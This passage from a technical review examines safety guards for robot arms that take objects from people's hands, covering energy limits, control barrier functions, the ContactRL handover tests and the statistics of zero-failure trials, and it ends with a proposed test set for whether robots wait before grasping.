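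The researchers checked the guard by having the arm press on a force-measuring device that imitated five body parts. They tested each of four shapes five times on each body part, and none of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. But they entered the body part's position manually, so the tests confirm that the energy calculation and the braking work, but not that a camera would find the person's hand.

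Allowing contact also saves time. In tests that replayed recordings of six people working at a table, the arm completed 92.6% as much of its path with SARA shield as with no guard. With a guard that had to stop the arm before any contact, it completed 59.2%.

### The guard in a real handover

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) used a similar guard on policies learned from demonstrations. In one task, a real arm took blocks from a person's moving hand and put them in a box. The energy limit was 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.014 joules for a trapped one. For an effective mass of 4 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36 and 8 centimetres per second.

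Two policies each ran 30 times with the guard and 30 times without it. A diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short sequence of movements, succeeded every time without the guard and 97% of the time with it. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, succeeded 77% of the time without the guard and 80% with it. Every unguarded attempt broke the energy limit at some point, and no guarded attempt did.

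Breaking the limit here means that the arm had too much energy when contact was possible, whether or not it hit anyone. The guard uses the same definition to decide when to brake, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the program worked as written. Force readings from the hand would have been stronger evidence.

The guard slows the arm but never steers it off the policy's path. Römer and colleagues designed it this way because demonstrations rarely include sudden swerves, and a learned policy may not be able to recover from one. They also gave the policy no direct information about the arm's speed, so that slowing down would not produce unfamiliar inputs. When the arm sorted blocks next to a person, it succeeded 80% of the time with this guard and 43% of the time with one that could push it off its path.

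### Guards based on barrier functions

The guard that did worse in that comparison used a control barrier function. To build one, an engineer defines a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The guard then accepts a command only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ × *h*

The rule lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero, so *h* never becomes negative. The constant γ determines how late the guard intervenes. If the policy's command breaks the rule, the guard searches for the closest command that satisfies it.

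Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) apply this to speed and separation monitoring in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Their *h* is the smallest distance between robot and person that the program predicts during an emergency stop, minus a 25-centimetre margin. They assume the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second.

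Suppose an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second and a hand moving at 0.64 are 80 centimetres apart and heading straight for each other. During an emergency stop, the arm would travel another 12.5 centimetres and the hand about 22, so the predicted minimum distance is 45 centimetres and *h* is 20 centimetres. One of the researchers' controllers uses a γ of 9.65, which at this distance lets *h* fall at up to 1.9 metres per second. Because the arm and hand are closing at 1.14 metres per second, *h* is falling at that rate, which is within the limit, and the guard doesn't slow the arm. It starts to do so when they are about 72 centimetres apart. With a γ of 2, it would start at 1.17 metres.

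The researchers compared their controllers with a conventional one that could only slow the arm along a fixed path. In 15,000 simulated seconds, the conventional controller completed 41 rounds of picking and placing. A barrier-function controller that could leave the path completed 994, but it strayed far from the path. Another version, which limited the detours, reduced the average deviation by 63%. Detours seem to suit a robot following a programmed path better than a learned policy, which has to choose its next action from wherever the detour leaves the robot.

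When no command satisfies the inequality, for instance because sensor data arrived late, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as the motors allow. Barrier functions can also conflict, as when the only way to keep clear of a person's face is to move toward their hand. Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) rank the robot's tasks so that the program relaxes the less important ones first, in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*. The guarantee for a limit no longer holds once the program has relaxed it.

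### What the proofs assume

Each guarantee depends on conditions that the guard cannot enforce.

| Guard | Sensors | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff | Measure every joint of the body within a known error | Moves no faster than 2.0 m/s | Follows its planned path exactly |
| SARA shield | Have a known maximum error and delay | Moves no faster than 1.6 m/s and does not move into harmful contact | Has a known mass and a known maximum deviation from its path |
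| Parma and colleagues | Give the person's position, speed and acceleration | Keeps the same acceleration during the stop, with errors covered by the margin | Reacts in 0.15 s and brakes at the assumed rate |

SARA shield's assumption about the person fits a handover least well, because a giver deliberately moves their hand toward the robot. In the spring model used to set speed limits, an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms moving at 0.48 metres per second transfers about 0.06 joules to a free, motionless hand. If the hand approaches at 0.64 metres per second, as in a calm offer, the energy rises to 0.33 joules, which is within the guarantee because the limit for blunt contact is 0.49 joules. A sudden lunge at 1.6 metres per second falls outside the guarantee because it raises the energy to 1.1 joules, more than twice the limit.

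Parma and colleagues' camera tracks 18 points on the body, including the wrists but not the fingertips. An adult's fingertips can be nearly 20 centimetres beyond the wrist, and that distance uses up most of the 25-centimetre margin. The rest has to cover the mug and any errors in predicting the hand's movement.

Some newer guards use a learned model to identify what to protect. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the hazard when the robot starts a task, and other software then locates and tracks it. If the model identifies the wrong object, the guard will keep the arm away from that object instead of the real hazard. A second person's hand that appears later might get no protection. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) concludes that absolute guarantees remain difficult for such learned guards in unmodelled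 surroundings.

The guard also has to cover any part of the robot that could cause harm. *VLPSA* (2026) extends protection to the robot's whole body and anything it is holding, such as a knife. But limiting the arm's kinetic energy does not stop the gripper's motor from squeezing. The survey of robotic hands found no standard that addresses pinching and crushing by multi-fingered hands.

### ContactRL and 360 real handovers

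ContactRL, Mulkana and colleagues' system for picking small objects off an open palm, combines a policy trained to touch people gently with a guard.

The policy learned by trial and error in simulation, with a reward made up of four parts:

- **Reaching:** 500 points for reaching the object, and a small penalty for distance until then.
- **Force:** on contact, 50 minus the force in newtons, so gentle contact earns points and anything above 50 newtons loses them.
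- **Smoothness:** a penalty for abrupt changes in movement.
- **Approach:** an incentive to take large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it.

Mulkana and colleagues chose 50 newtons as the threshold for discomfort. A policy trained only to reach the object exceeded it in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, and using all four parts reduced it to 0.2%.

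A reward still does not enforce a limit. In the final version the force term counts double, so an attempt that ends in contact scores 500 + 2 × (50 − force), ignoring the two smaller terms. A touch at 10 newtons scores 580 points and one at 60 newtons scores 480. The total stays positive below 300 newtons, a force that could seriously hurt someone, so hitting the hand too hard scored better than staying away at any force below that.

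The researchers therefore added a guard based on a barrier function, *h*, which equals 0.30 joules minus the kinetic energy of the moving gripper, ½ × *m* × *v*², with *m* set at 0.93 kilograms. If the policy commands a speed above the resulting limit of 0.80 metres per second, the guard reduces the speed without changing the direction.

This cap does not by itself keep the force below 50 newtons. With the specification's stiffness for a hand, the spring formula gives a force of about 130 newtons when a 0.93-kilogram mass moving at 0.80 metres per second hits a free hand, and about 210 newtons if the hand is resting on a counter. That mass is also very low for an arm with a gripper. With an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, as in the SARA shield test, the force on the resting hand would be about 450 newtons. Even with a free hand and the lower mass, the gripper would have to move at no more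 than 0.30 metres per second to keep the force below 50 newtons.

Mulkana and colleagues then tested the guarded policy on a real arm. Twelve people held each of five objects in two positions, three times per position, for a total of 360 handovers. The peak force was below 7 newtons in 95% of them. In the other 5%, or about 18 handovers, it was between 7 and 10 newtons. These were not failures, because 10 newtons is at most a fifth of the researchers' threshold.

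Forces this low suggest that the policy had slowed down well before contact, since the guard would have allowed far more. They are good evidence that the robot pressed gently on these people's palms. They are weaker evidence about pain from small objects, because the sensor measured force, not pressure. The screws and the cylinder produced the highest forces. A screw pressing with 10 newtons on a tenth of a square centimetre of skin would exceed the pressure at which three in four of Behrens and colleagues' volunteers felt pain in the palm.

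The sensor was also in the robot's wrist, so it could detect the gripper pushing down on the palm but not the jaws pinching skin. In separate reaching tests, the gripper missed its target by more than a centimetre half of the time, and its vertical error averaged 4.2 centimetres. People sometimes moved their hand to correct for this, and the researchers had asked them to be cautious. The object was always lying on an open palm for the robot to take, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could recognise an offer.

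### What a clean record can show

None of the 360 handovers exceeded 10 newtons, but this does not mean that the risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if an event has not happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n* when *n* is more than 30.

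The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the risk in each trial is *p*. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so seeing no events would be unlikely if the risk were higher.

The table applies the rule to several trial counts. Römer and colleagues ran 60 guarded handovers, HandoverSim's default test has 144 scenes, and Mulkana and colleagues ran 360 handovers. The last column shows what the highest plausible risk would mean for a robot that takes 200 objects a day.

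| Trials without a failure | Risk could be as high as | Failures at 200 handovers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10 a day |
| 144 | 2.1% | 4 a day |
| 360 | 0.8% | Between 1 and 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which 30 handovers by the same person are not. Mulkana and colleagues found that some people consistently experienced higher forces than others. If the robot presses too hard only on people who hold their hands in a certain way, the number of people tested matters more than the number of handovers. After tests with 12 people and no failures, the robot could still exceed 10 newtons with as many as 22% of the population.

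Testing becomes impractical for serious injuries. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one dangerous event per million hours, a company would need about three million hours without one. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years. A thousand robots could do it in 125 days, but if one event occurred, they would need about 4.7 million hours in total. If the company retrained the policy, it would have to start the test again, because the new network might behave differently.

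A company could run three million hours in simulation instead, but this would only establish the risk to simulated people.

### What the standards' failure rates mean

Safety standards also use rates per hour, which are easy to confuse with the results of such tests. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that the usual measure is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. This measure applies to a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a sensor detects someone.

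According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2:2025 sets a default of performance level *d* for a protective stop and a reduced-speed function, and level *c* for an emergency stop. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a member of the committee that wrote the standard puts level *d* at between one and ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. The 2011 edition also required duplicate hardware, but the 2025 edition lets designers omit it if the rate is below 4.43 failures per ten million hours.

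Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from how long each component lasts and what share of its faults the system detects, so they do not have to run a robot for millions of hours to measure it. For example, a single circuit reaches the required rate if its average time to a dangerous failure is 62 years and its self-checks catch 90% of such faults.

The calculation covers a relay that sticks or a sensor that breaks, but not a policy that mistakes a sip for an offer while all the hardware is working. The committee member writes that in complex technology, design faults are more of a concern than random hardware failures. A learned policy's mistakes are design faults, because the same network will tend to make the same mistake in every robot that uses it. A robot can therefore have a protective stop that fails once in two million hours and an offer detector that is wrong one time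 in fifteen.

If the guard itself uses machine learning, EU law may also require an outside assessment.

### A test set for waiting

No benchmark described so far measures whether a robot waits when it should. The test set proposed here combines situations that caused trouble in handover experiments with situations the experiments left out.

| Situation | What the person does | The robot fails if |
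|---|---|---|
| Held but not offered | Drinks, reads the label, or talks with the mug in one hand | The gripper closes on the mug |
| Offered to someone else | Holds the mug out to a person standing beside the robot | The arm reaches between them or the gripper closes |
| Withdrawn offer | Brings the mug forward, then draws it back when it is 50, 20 or 5 centimetres from the gripper | The gripper follows the mug or closes |
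| Hesitation | Stops halfway for two seconds, then continues or turns away | The gripper closes during the pause |
| A second person's hand | Offers the mug while someone else reaches for it | The gripper closes while the other hand is near |

The shortest withdrawal distance matters because several robots stop tracking the hand over the last 10 centimetres. The hesitation test would identify robots that treat any still hand as an offer.

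As in HazardArena, each test needs a matching trial. In this one, the same person actually offers the mug. Without it, a robot that never moved would pass. The testers would report how often the gripper closed on something nobody had offered, and how often the robot left a real offer unanswered for more than, say, five seconds. They should also record when the arm first moved, since moving partway toward an unclear offer can be reasonable.

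The testers should not combine the two numbers into one accuracy score, because real offers are much rarer in a kitchen than in these paired trials.

To show that the robot wrongly takes an object less than 1% of the time in each situation, the testers would need about 300 trials of each situation without a failure, or 1,500 in all, plus the matching offers. A hundred people could each do three trials of each kind, and the testers could report results separately for left-handed people and for people with a tremor or limited reach.

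The safety guard should stay on throughout, the gripper should have soft jaws and a low grip force, and a dummy hand should replace the person's hand in the closest withdrawals. Testers should record what the policy proposed as well as what the arm did. If the gripper stayed open only because the guard stopped the arm near someone's fingers, the policy did not wait, and it might take the mug the next time the person's hand is further away.
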